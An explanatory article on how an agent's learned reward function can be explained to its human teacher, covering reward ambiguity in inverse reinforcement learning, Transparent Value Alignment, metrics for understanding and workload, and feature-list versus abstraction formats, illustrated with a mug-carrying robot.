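# Explaining an agent's learned reward function to its human teacher: which kinds of explanation help

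## The agent, the human teacher and the learned reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each state or course of action, and an artificial agent, such as a household robot or a route-planning program, chooses its actions to make that number as large as possible. Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Sanneman (2023) observes in her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, that people, including experts, often cannot list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form that an agent can plan with. A common alternative is to let the agent infer the reward function from a human teacher, a person who knows the goal and demonstrates the task, pushes a robot arm onto a better path, or picks the better of two behaviours. The wider problem of getting an agent to pursue what people actually want is called value alignment.

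The inference can go wrong without the teacher noticing. A learned reward function may contain a gap, meaning a respect in which it is wrong or undetermined compared with what the teacher wants, and a teacher who watches the agent do well in familiar surroundings cannot see the gap directly. One proposed remedy is for the agent to explain its learned reward function to the teacher in numbers, sentences, demonstrations or pictures. An explanation helps only if the teacher understands it and then teaches better because of it. Evidence that teachers understand an explanation is only weak evidence that it improves their teaching.

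Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this setting in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and later work builds on their formulation. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot always aims to maximize the human's reward, but it begins uncertain about what that reward is. With this aim, a robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, whereas a robot that simply copied people's desires would want coffee itself.

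### Features, weights and a mug of coffee

The simplest reward function in general use is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is a state of the world, φ(s) is a list of features, and w is a list of weights. A feature is a measurable aspect of the situation, such as distance to a laptop, and its weight determines how much it counts in the reward. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete path of a robot arm. Its reward is the sum of the rewards of its states. This equals adding up the features along the path and then applying the weights once.

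*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated arm that carries a cup of coffee, with features for distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. Designers can write the features by hand, learn them from data, or have a language model propose them from a description of the task. In each case, the agent can put weight only on features in the set, and much of the research assumes the set is complete.

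In a smaller version of that scene, with invented numbers, a robot carries a mug across a table. Three features matter: how upright the mug is, how low it stays over the table, and how far it stays from the laptop. Each route is scored from 0 to 1 on each feature, and higher is better. The teacher's weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. During the lessons, however, the laptop was at the far edge of the table, and every path the arm could take kept the mug equally far from it. The agent learned weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

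Then somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table. Route A runs straight past it, while Route B goes around it and requires the arm to lift the mug a little higher.

| | Upright | Low over the table | Distance from the laptop | Teacher's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| Agent's weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | | |
| Route A (past the laptop) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
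| Route B (round the laptop) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

For the teacher, route A is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and route B is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.91. The agent drops the last term from both sums and gets 0.70 and 0.64. So it takes route A and carries the coffee past the laptop, though the teacher values that route 0.18 less than route B. She would not have seen this problem in the lessons, because with the laptop at the edge of the table the two sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

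*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a paper on robots that learn from pushes to the arm, describes one person who wants the coffee lower over the table and another who wants it kept away from a laptop.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

The zero in the agent's weights comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. The usual version assumes that the teacher is good at the task but not perfect, so that she picks better trajectories more often than worse ones:

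P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′))

The left side is the probability that she demonstrates trajectory ξ if her weights are w. The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ she could have chosen, and β measures how reliably she picks the good ones. The agent looks for the weights that make the observed demonstrations probable.

If the stationary laptop's distance has the same value c on every available path, the laptop term in this formula contributes the factor exp(β w₃c) to the numerator and to every term of the sum in the denominator, so the factor cancels. The demonstrations are exactly as probable with a laptop weight of 0.3 as with a weight of 0 or a negative weight. The weight therefore has to come from an assumption outside the data, and an agent that assumes weights are small until shown otherwise will choose 0.

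An inattentive teacher can produce the same result even when she can see the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a teacher who cares about the laptop but concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. They model this by giving each feature its own β, where a value near zero means that the teacher paid that feature no attention while demonstrating. In the formula, each β multiplies its feature's weight, so ignoring a feature has the same effect on the demonstrations as not caring about it, and the agent cannot tell the two apart from the demonstrations alone.

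Both cases are examples of reward ambiguity, in which many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three sources of it. First, a reward function that gives every action the same number makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the teacher did. Second, multiplying a reward function by a positive constant changes no choice, so the robot would behave the same with weights of 5, 2 and 3 as with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Third, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions, as in the mug example.

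More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically remain consistent with a given source of data even when the data are infinite. The paper adds that an agent often does not need the one true reward function, because every candidate that fits the data may lead to the same behaviour in the situations that matter. In the mug example, route A beats route B by 0.06 minus 0.8 times the laptop weight, so any laptop weight above 0.075 makes the robot correctly choose route B. An agent that had learned a weight of 0.1 would therefore take the right route on this table, even though its weight was far from the true one.

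Combining sources of data can remove some of the ambiguity, since a comparison may settle what a demonstration left open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) mentions this option and the more common one, which is to add assumptions until only one reward function is left. This gives the agent the numbers it needs to plan, but it doesn't show the teacher how much evidence supports them. A weight of 0 looks the same whether it rests on fifty informative demonstrations or on none.

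### Teaching well means knowing what the agent believes

A single demonstration with the laptop in the way would do much to correct the mug robot's reward function, but the teacher has no reason to give one if she thinks the robot has already learned about laptops.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how strongly good teaching depends on the learner. In their toy example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples gives her the most value from her own items, 1.02. But a robot that expects her to maximize the value of her own two items will infer from two staples that she prefers staples, estimating on average that she values them three times as much as paperclips, and will make 90 staples. These are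 worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

She can find that move only if she knows how the robot will interpret her actions. The same paper proves that some optimal pair of strategies for human and robot depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions. In simulations over 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot estimated the reward better when teachers chose demonstrations to instruct it than when they performed the task expertly. However, these teachers were algorithms with access to the true reward and the robot's learning rule.

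A human teacher cannot directly observe what an agent has learned about the reward. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in their model of a person who teaches a robot through her actions, but they assume that she can compute the robot's belief or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her mistakes as random noise. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) doubt that people can always do this, since keeping track of an agent's beliefs over a long interaction may exceed human cognitive limits. They suggest that the agent report its current understanding of the reward so that the teacher does not have to reconstruct it.

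### The argument for explanation, in four steps

Put as a chain, the case for explaining a learned reward to its teacher goes like this:

1. Without an explanation, the teacher does not see the gap.
2. The explanation reveals the gap to her.
3. She then gives different and more informative teaching.
4. The agent learns the right reward from that teaching.

Each step can fail while the others hold.

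Sometimes the teacher can see the gap without help. A person with a hand on a robot arm notices when the coffee drifts over the laptop, and in one scenario in *Physical Interaction as Communication* the robot keeps clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections. An explanation would add little there. It would help more when the agent's behaviour during teaching looks right, as with the mug, or when the teacher misunderstands the learner. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) calls the second condition teacher-model drift, the difference between what the teacher thinks the agent knows and what it knows. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites research that traces such mismatches to a conflict between what teachers intend and how the robot actually learns. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) notes that work in the tradition of Hadfield-Menell and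 colleagues aims at agents whose values converge on the teacher's in the long run, but doesn't provide a way to check whether they have converged.

Letting the agent ask the questions avoids relying on the teacher's wrong picture. The paper on understanding statements notes that an agent that chooses its questions by consulting its own belief cannot suffer from teacher-model drift. But this gives up the teacher's ability to pick more informative examples than the agent would. Explanation is meant to keep that ability and correct the picture it depends on.

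An accurate explanation may still fail to reveal the gap. Suppose the mug robot names its two heaviest weights, 0.5 for keeping the mug upright and 0.2 for keeping it low over the table. Neither mentions the laptop. If the robot instead shows a rollout, a run on its current learned reward, with the laptop still at the edge of the table, the teacher sees a flawless delivery. The full list of weights would show her that the laptop's weight is zero, but in a task with thirty features she would have to find it among the other twenty-nine.

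Knowing about the gap does not guarantee better teaching either. People do adapt their demonstrations when they mean to teach, which gives some reason for optimism. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) model a teacher who picks each demonstration according to how strongly an observer would infer the true reward from it. In two experiments, one with simple goals and one with rewards built from features, people's demonstrations matched the model's qualitative predictions. But a person may know what to show and be unable to show it. Someone who neglected the laptop because keeping a mug upright took all her attention will find the task just as demanding the next time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier method, which asked for new demonstrations, and propose easier questions instead.

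The agent then has to draw the right conclusion from the better teaching. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person wants soup, but the robot starts with a strong belief that she wants salad. At one point she waits where someone making salad would have added spinach. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe fails to infer that she wants soup. A robot that expects her to correct its mistakes interprets the same pause as a hint and changes its estimate. With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated human, the human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the robot interpreted actions as teaching, and 46% of the time when both followed the standard approach.

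Old demonstrations can also interfere with learning. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as equally informative, so it pools a few careful passes round the laptop with the many careless ones that came before. For this reason, Merker and colleagues weight the two sets differently in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, according to which features the teacher was attending to. Even a perfectly clear demonstration may not determine a weight exactly. If the teacher takes route B rather than route A, and the agent trusts her choice completely and has the other two weights right, it learns only that her laptop weight is above 0.075. The weight could still be 0.1 or 0.3, and the difference could matter on another table.

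### Transparent Value Alignment

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) gave this exchange its name. Sanneman's later MIT thesis describes the paradigm as a "two-way communication and inference process". The teacher acts, and the agent infers her reward function from her actions. The agent then gives an explanation, from which the teacher infers what it has learned so far. She adjusts her teaching, and the cycle repeats. Earlier accounts of value alignment included the agent's inference but left the teacher to watch the agent and work out for herself what it had learned.

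Sanneman and Shah's claim about the benefit of the loop covers all four steps. In their 2021 paper, they write that people who can see where the gaps are will teach more efficiently and effectively, so the team's performance will improve sooner. The experiment they proposed there is narrower. Participants would receive an explanation of a reward function and then answer questions or give demonstrations to show what they had understood, but they would not go on to teach the agent a goal of their own. This is a sensible place to begin, since an explanation that people don't understand is unlikely to improve their teaching, but a good result would support the second step and leave the last two untested.

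### Feature-space and policy-space explanations

The 2021 paper also sorts explanations into two families, and the division has proved useful.

A feature-space explanation states which features count and by how much. The mug robot might display "upright 0.5, low over the table 0.2, distance from the laptop 0". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a policy-space explanation shows what the agent does, or would do, because of its reward. The mug robot might carry the mug along route A while the teacher watches.

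In this example, few explanations would work better than the list of weights, because the teacher can see the zero and know what is missing. She may still not know how the agent will behave as a result, because turning weights into behaviour takes a kind of calculation that the agent does and people mostly do not. She would have to score both routes to see that a laptop weight of 0.05 is dangerous on this table and a weight of 0.1 is harmless. The list also requires features that a person can understand, and Sanneman and Shah note that a reward function learned by a deep neural network may not have any.

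A teacher watching the agent take route A sees at once that it carries coffee past a laptop, but she can't see why. An agent with the correct laptop weight of 0.3 and an inflated weight of 0.9 for staying low would score the routes 1.43 and 1.40, and would also take route A. The two agents need different lessons, but to tell them apart the teacher has to infer a reward function from behaviour, so she faces the same ambiguity that misled the agent. Another run would distinguish them if somebody thought to choose a table where the two candidate rewards lead to different routes.

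Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-space explanations would lead to better understanding when the reward and the environment are simple. They expected policy-space explanations to work better when there are many features, the features are hard to interpret, or the environment is large.

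## How a teacher's understanding and effort are measured

To test predictions like these, researchers have to measure how well someone understands a reward function. Sanneman and Shah surveyed the field in 2021 and found no standard way to do this. In one earlier experiment, people picked out the agent's best trajectory. In another, they predicted its actions and described its method in their own words, and in a third, they rated how helpful, sociable and intelligent the robot seemed. Sanneman and Shah proposed using four assessments together, two about features and two about behaviour.

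### Four tests of understanding

In *free response*, participants describe in their own words how they think the robot makes decisions and which factors matter more. Researchers code each answer into a set of features, F_H, and a set of pairwise comparisons, W_H, such as "upright counts more than laptop". F_R and W_R are the corresponding sets for the robot.

free response = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|

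The score is the number of items that appear in both the participant's answer and the robot's reward function, divided by the number that appear in either. A participant who names exactly the right features in the right order scores 1.

*Feature sub-selection* uses the same formula. Participants get a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses, and they select the relevant ones and give them relative weights. The researcher doesn't have to interpret free text, but the list can suggest features that participants wouldn't have thought of themselves.

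Suppose the teacher in the mug example assumes the robot has learned exactly what she wants. She names upright, laptop and table, in that order, which gives three features and three comparisons. If the robot's set includes all three features, she matches it on five of seven items and scores 0.71. But the robot gives the laptop a weight of zero, so a researcher might reasonably leave it out of the robot's set. That set then has two features and one comparison, and she matches it on three of six items and scores 0.5. The formula doesn't specify which count is right, and the choice changes the score for exactly the kind of gap a teacher needs to find.

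*Preference elicitation* turns to behaviour. Participants see several trajectories at a time and choose the one that is best under the robot's reward. With q_H for their answers and q_R for the correct ones, the score is the share they get right:

preference elicitation = |q_H ∩ q_R| / |q_R|

If each question offers two trajectories, guessing gives about 0.5.

For *best demonstration*, participants produce the trajectory that they believe is optimal for the robot:

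best demonstration = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here R is the robot's reward, ξ* is the best trajectory under it, and ξ_H is the participant's trajectory. The regret, R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H), is the reward lost by following the participant's trajectory instead of the best one.

Sanneman and Shah add the free-response and feature sub-selection scores to get a feature-space score, and add the preference elicitation and best demonstration scores to get a policy-space score. The sum of all four is an overall score. This overall score is convenient but loses information, because a participant who can recite the weights but can't predict the agent's behaviour may get the same total as one who predicts it well but can't name the features.

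### Feature ranking and a revised best demonstration

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one feature measure and one behavioural measure. For *feature ranking*, participants put a given list of features in order of importance, and only the pairwise comparisons count:

feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

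W_GT is the set of comparisons that are true of the reward function being explained. The mug robot ranks upright first, then table, then laptop, which gives three comparisons: upright over table, upright over laptop, and table over laptop. The teacher thinks the order is upright, laptop, table, so she agrees with the robot on the two comparisons that involve upright but reverses the third. The two sets contain four different comparisons and share two, so she scores 0.5.

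That is less impressive than it sounds, because ordering three features at random would score 0.4 on average. The score also depends on the number of features. With ten features, swapping two neighbours would leave 44 shared comparisons out of 46, so the same mistake would score 0.96. Comparing feature-ranking scores between a simple reward and a complicated one therefore needs some care.

The revised best demonstration brings in ξ⁻, the worst possible trajectory:

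best demonstration = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

We can apply it to the mug by adding a route C, on which the arm tips the mug and lifts it high over the table. C scores 0.2 for upright, 0.5 for low and 0.5 for distance from the laptop.

| | Teacher's score | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Route A (past the laptop) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Route B (round the laptop) | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Route C (tipped and high) | 0.35 | 0.20 |

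The teacher predicts route B, but the robot's best route is A, so her score is 1 − (0.70 − 0.64) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.88. The 2021 formula would have given 0.91.

The two versions give similar scores here, but the older one simplifies to R(ξ_H) / R(ξ*), so it depends on where the zero of the reward is set. Subtracting 1 from every route's score doesn't change the robot's behavior, but it makes the robot's best route worth −0.30 and the teacher's worth −0.36. Her score is then 1.2, which is higher than the score for a perfect answer. In the revised formula the subtraction cancels, so her score stays at 0.88. The revised formula requires finding the worst possible trajectory, which Sanneman and colleagues assume is feasible when the task has a fixed length.

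### How a high behavioural score can hide a misunderstood feature

The teacher predicted the wrong route because she mistakenly believes that the robot avoids laptops, yet her score is 0.88, which looks like good understanding.

Her score stays high because the formula measures her mistake in units of the robot's reward. The robot gives the laptop no weight, so the extra distance she puts between mug and laptop doesn't change the reward. She loses 0.06 only because route B lifts the mug a little. If the arm could go round the laptop without lifting the mug, she would score a perfect 1 with the same false belief. A teacher who wrongly thinks the agent has learned about a feature will often lose little on this measure, because that feature is missing from the reward used for scoring.

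There is also the question of what counts as a low score. Someone who picked among the three routes at random would average 0.63.

Harder test cases can reveal more of a teacher's mistakes. If going round the laptop meant raising the arm much further, so that route B scored only 0.3 for staying low, the teacher would still expect the robot to take route B, and her score would fall to 0.72. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants watch demonstrations and then predict the robot's path in environments they haven't seen before, which at least prevents them from repeating a remembered path. Marking each prediction right or wrong, as in preference elicitation, would also be stricter, because the teacher's choice between A and B would count as wrong.

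Feature ranking does register her mistake, but it ignores the size of the weights. Suppose a second teacher believes the robot's weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.19. Her order is correct, so she scores 1. But with those weights route B is worth 0.81 and route A 0.72, so she too expects the robot to go round the laptop. Asking a teacher directly whether the laptop affects the robot's choices at all would better show whether she has seen this gap. Of the measures above, feature sub-selection comes closest to doing that, provided the researcher leaves features of zero weight out of the robot's set.

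### Feature alignment and policy alignment

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested whether such measures capture the same thing. They ran a human-subject experiment with four metrics and analyzed the results with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, the two tests may measure the same thing.

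Sanneman reports in her thesis that the factor analysis found two components. *Feature alignment* is how similar the human's features and weights are to the agent's. *Policy alignment* is the similarity between the behaviours that follow from the two reward functions. The 2021 proposal had already defined feature-space and policy-space scores separately, and the factor analysis gave evidence for this division. The analysis covered only four metrics, so a larger set might reveal finer distinctions.

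A study should report both components, because they can respond differently to the same explanation. When Sanneman and colleagues varied the accuracy of their explanations, feature ranking followed accuracy in both tasks, but best demonstration did so in only one.

Researchers can also use the metrics to check either how well a person understands the agent's reward after an explanation or how well the agent's reward matches the person's after a round of teaching. In the mug example, both comparisons give a feature ranking of 0.5 because the teacher assumes that the robot shares her weights. The first score reflects her mistake about the robot's reward, and the second reflects the robot's mistake about her goal. Neither comparison requires the person to write down her reward function, which she often couldn't do.

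Factor analysis identifies scores that rise and fall together, but it can't establish that a teacher with high scores goes on to teach better.

### Workload and the NASA Task Load Index

Understanding an explanation also takes effort from the teacher. Sanneman and colleagues define mental workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. They warn that if an explanation contains too much, the teacher may take in only part of it, or nothing.

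The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates her mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so that a high number always means more load. In the original procedure she then goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and says which of the two contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight:

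workload = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n₆r₆) / 15

Each r is a rating and each n is a count between 0 and 5. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings.

The two methods can give quite different scores. Say a teacher has just studied a list of thirty weights and rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, time pressure 30, performance 40, effort 60 and frustration 30. The plain average is 40. If she picks mental demand five times, effort four times, performance three times, frustration twice and time pressure once, the weighted score is 53.

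Researchers can also measure workload by giving people a second task and seeing how much their performance on it suffers, or by recording heart rate and eye movements. Physiological recording is more invasive and harder to arrange outside a laboratory. The evidence on how explanations in general affect workload is mixed, whichever measure is used. Sanneman and colleagues cite studies in which more transparency lowered workload, others in which it raised workload, and others in which it had little effect.

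A low workload score is good news only next to a decent understanding score. A blank screen would demand almost nothing of the teacher.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

All the tests so far examine the person. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead measure how well a reward function fits what a person wants, and give the number to a practitioner who has to choose a reward function on her behalf. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares two rankings of the same trajectories, one made by the person whose preferences matter and one that follows from the reward function:

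coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In the paper's example, a reward function gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. Its ranking of the four options agrees with theirs on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

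For the mug, the teacher ranks the routes B, A, C and the robot ranks them A, B, C, which gives a coefficient of (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. If she had ranked only routes from the original lessons, with the laptop at the far edge of the table, the two rankings would have matched and the coefficient would have been 1. Muslimani and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend using trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In the one task where they checked, coefficients from 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200, so a small set can be enough.

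Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the coefficient either. The same is true of potential-based shaping, a common method in which designers speed up learning by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Φ gives each state a value, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When the discounted terms are summed over an endless trajectory, they all cancel except −Φ of the starting state. The total rewards of trajectories that start in the same state therefore shift by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

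The coefficient also measures the degree of agreement. *Value Alignment Verification* defines exact alignment as a yes-or-no property, which holds if every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the human's. A robot's reward can pass that test and still rank two mediocre trajectories differently from the human's, which matters if the agent will behave in mediocre ways while it learns.

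Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. Participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent on a small grid that has to avoid hunger and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They were given a ranking of 12 trajectories that stood in for an expert's preferences. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also had the coefficient, and to 95% with an added plot of the two rankings. Average workload, on a modified Task Load Index that runs from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot. Participants were also faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and doesn't include the time needed to rank the trajectories.

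The gain in correct choices is large for such a small study, but it isn't clear that it came from understanding. Participants had been told to look for agreement with the expert, and the coefficient measures agreement with the expert's ranking, so they could choose the higher number without understanding either reward function. Most participants (91%) voted that the conditions with the coefficient improved their understanding, but this measures only perceived understanding. Two participants disliked having the coefficient without the plot because they found the number too condensed to show where the rankings differed.

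### Understanding, satisfaction and better teaching

That vote measures satisfaction, and experiments often collect several similar ratings. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for instance, Merker and colleagues have participants rate how easy the robot's questions were, whether they understood the purpose of the questions, and whether they could express what the robot needed to learn. The "understanding" rating records whether people felt they knew why the robot was asking, not whether they knew its weights.

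A teacher's self-report can test their understanding if researchers have something to check it against. In the human study in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, participants rate after each turn how much the robot has learned about where each object should go, and researchers can compare that rating with what the robot has learned. Participants also rate their confidence in their own teaching, but that confidence could be high even if they have taught the robot nothing. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports understanding, workload and subjective ratings separately, so readers can see when they disagree.

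To measure the quality of later teaching, researchers score the agent after the lesson. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues combine each participant's new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and train a reward function on the result. They use that function to select trajectories, then score the trajectories with the true reward. A mug robot with a laptop weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would get the maximum score, because it would still take route B. *CRED* (2026), a study in which people teach by choosing between pairs of robot trajectories, instead correlates the learned reward function with the true one, so a wrong weight can lower the score even when the robot's behaviour is right.

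Both procedures require the experimenter to know the true reward, so in practice the experimenter assigns the participant a goal. *CRED* told participants that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. *Asking Smarter Questions* first showed participants three trajectories chosen under the true reward. A participant who misunderstood the assigned goal would look like a bad teacher, even if she taught her own version of it perfectly.

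In a best demonstration, the teacher shows the path she thinks the robot will take, whereas in a lesson she shows the path it should take. The two are easy to confuse because she shows a path for the robot in both, but the correct paths can differ. The mug robot will take route A, past the laptop, so route A is the correct best demonstration, even though the teacher should show route B when teaching the robot.

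If the agent's reward function doesn't improve after a lesson, the teacher may have missed the gap, seen it but given a poor demonstration, or given a good one that the agent misinterpreted. The result alone isn't enough to tell which happened. An improvement doesn't prove that the teacher understands the reward function, either. When a robot requests a demonstration with the laptop in the way, a person may give exactly the right one without being able to name any of the function's weights. Detecting that lack of understanding requires a separate test.

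## Stating features and weights in full, in part or in groups

A robot can explain a linear reward function by listing every feature with its weight, or by listing only a few features. It can also merge several features or states and give a single number for the group, which produces a simplified reward called a reward abstraction. These formats differ in how much the teacher has to read and in which gaps she can still see.

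### The complete list

The mug robot's complete list has only three entries, so the teacher can hardly miss the laptop's zero.

The list includes only the features the robot has. If its designers never gave it a feature for laptops, the list would read "upright 0.5, low over the table 0.2", and the laptop would be missing rather than listed with a weight of zero. The teacher would probably notice this in a list of two entries, but in a list of thirty, a missing entry is harder to spot than a zero. The two faults also need different repairs, because a good demonstration can raise a weight from zero but can't put weight on a feature that doesn't exist.

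Weights can mislead even when they are correct, because their size depends on the units of the features. The mug example scores every feature from 0 to 1. Suppose a score of 1 for the laptop means a distance of 50 centimetres, and a correctly taught robot displays the laptop's weight per centimetre. That weight falls from 0.3 to 0.006, while the weight for keeping the mug upright is still 0.5. The robot would behave as the teacher wants, but she might conclude from the list that it almost ignores the laptop and use her next lesson to correct a problem that doesn't exist. A teacher can compare the weights in a list only if the features share a scale or she knows the scales well enough to convert them.

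The other difficulty is length. Behaviour depends on how the weights compare, and thirty weights make 435 pairs. The teacher won't check them all. She'll more likely look up the features she already has in mind, which works well if the gap involves one of them.

### A selected subset

A shorter explanation names only some of the features, and the obvious way to choose them is by the size of their weights. Under this rule, the mug robot leaves out the laptop when asked for its two most important features. A feature that the robot should have learned but didn't will rank at the bottom, so a short list will nearly always miss it. A short list is much better at revealing a feature that has too much weight. If the robot had learned a weight of 0.9 for keeping the mug low, it would name that feature first, and a teacher who wanted 0.2 would see the error at once.

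She can sometimes infer something about a feature the robot leaves out. If she knows that the robot has three features and has named the two heaviest, she can work out that the laptop's weight is at most 0.2, which is less than she wants. But she can't tell whether the robot will go round the laptop today, because on this table it does so at any weight above 0.075. A teacher who doesn't work this out may assume that the robot gives the laptop enough weight.

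The robot could instead name the features that decided a particular choice. Uprightness has the heaviest weight, but it doesn't affect the choice between routes A and B because the mug stays equally upright on both. The robot takes route A only because that route keeps the mug lower. If the robot reported only this, a teacher who expected the laptop to decide the choice would have a good clue. But the clue depends on the scene, because a correctly taught robot would give the same report with the laptop still at the far edge of the table.

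Any rule for choosing a subset of features assumes something about what the listener needs. Part of Sanneman's thesis addresses this problem with SAFE-AI, a framework for working out a user's informational needs from their role and context. For example, the two largest weights may be enough for someone who shares a kitchen with the robot, but its teacher needs to see the features it has failed to learn, which mostly have small weights.

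### A reward abstraction

Grouping keeps every feature in the explanation but gives less detail about each. Suppose the table also holds a vase and a notebook, each equally far from both routes, and the robot has learned about them correctly. The weights are again invented.

| Feature | Teacher's weight | Robot's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low over the table | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance from the vase | 0.3 | 0.3 |
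| Distance from the notebook | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.3 | 0 |

A designer would naturally group the first two features as "careful handling" and the other three as "keeping away from objects", then display each group's average weight, 0.35 and 0.2. The teacher reads that the robot gives 0.2 to keeping away from objects, a little less than she hoped for. If she takes this as the laptop's weight, she'll expect route B, which at 0.2 would beat route A by 0.82 to 0.72, but the robot will take route A. She is arguably worse off than with the two-item subset, which left her without information about the laptop, because she now has a wrong number for its weight.

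Grouping the features by weight would help more. If the laptop were by itself under "ignored", the teacher could see the gap as easily as in the complete list. So the value of an abstraction depends on which features share a group, and a grouping that makes sense in words may not keep the gap visible.

### Sanneman and Shah's comparison

Sanneman and Shah planned a study in 2021 of which explanation formats people understand best. It would compare six techniques, including both statements about features and displays of behaviour, in domains described along four axes of complexity. They aimed to test their prediction that displays of behaviour would become more effective than feature lists as domains became more complex.

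*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reports the experiments that followed in 2022, which compared a broad range of techniques on reward functions of differing complexity, measured by the number of features. As the number of features grew, participants reported more workload and understood the reward less well. Still, giving people direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions were the next most effective approach, and in the more complex settings they were also associated with lower workload and better subjective ratings.

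This counts against the 2021 prediction. More features did make the reward harder to understand, as expected, but direct information still ranked first. The reason may be that a long list is tiring to read but still clear. The reader can go back to it, look up one entry and ignore the others, whereas someone who watches a robot balance thirty features has to work out the effect of each from a single path.

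Part of the advantage of lists may come from the tests. Two of the four assessments in the 2021 suite ask participants for features and their relative weights, and participants who were given a list have just read the answers. Asking them to predict behaviour is a fairer way to compare a list with a demonstration. The overlap between list and test matters less for a teacher, because she mostly needs to identify which weight is wrong. But an overall score that adds the four assessments together favours lists.

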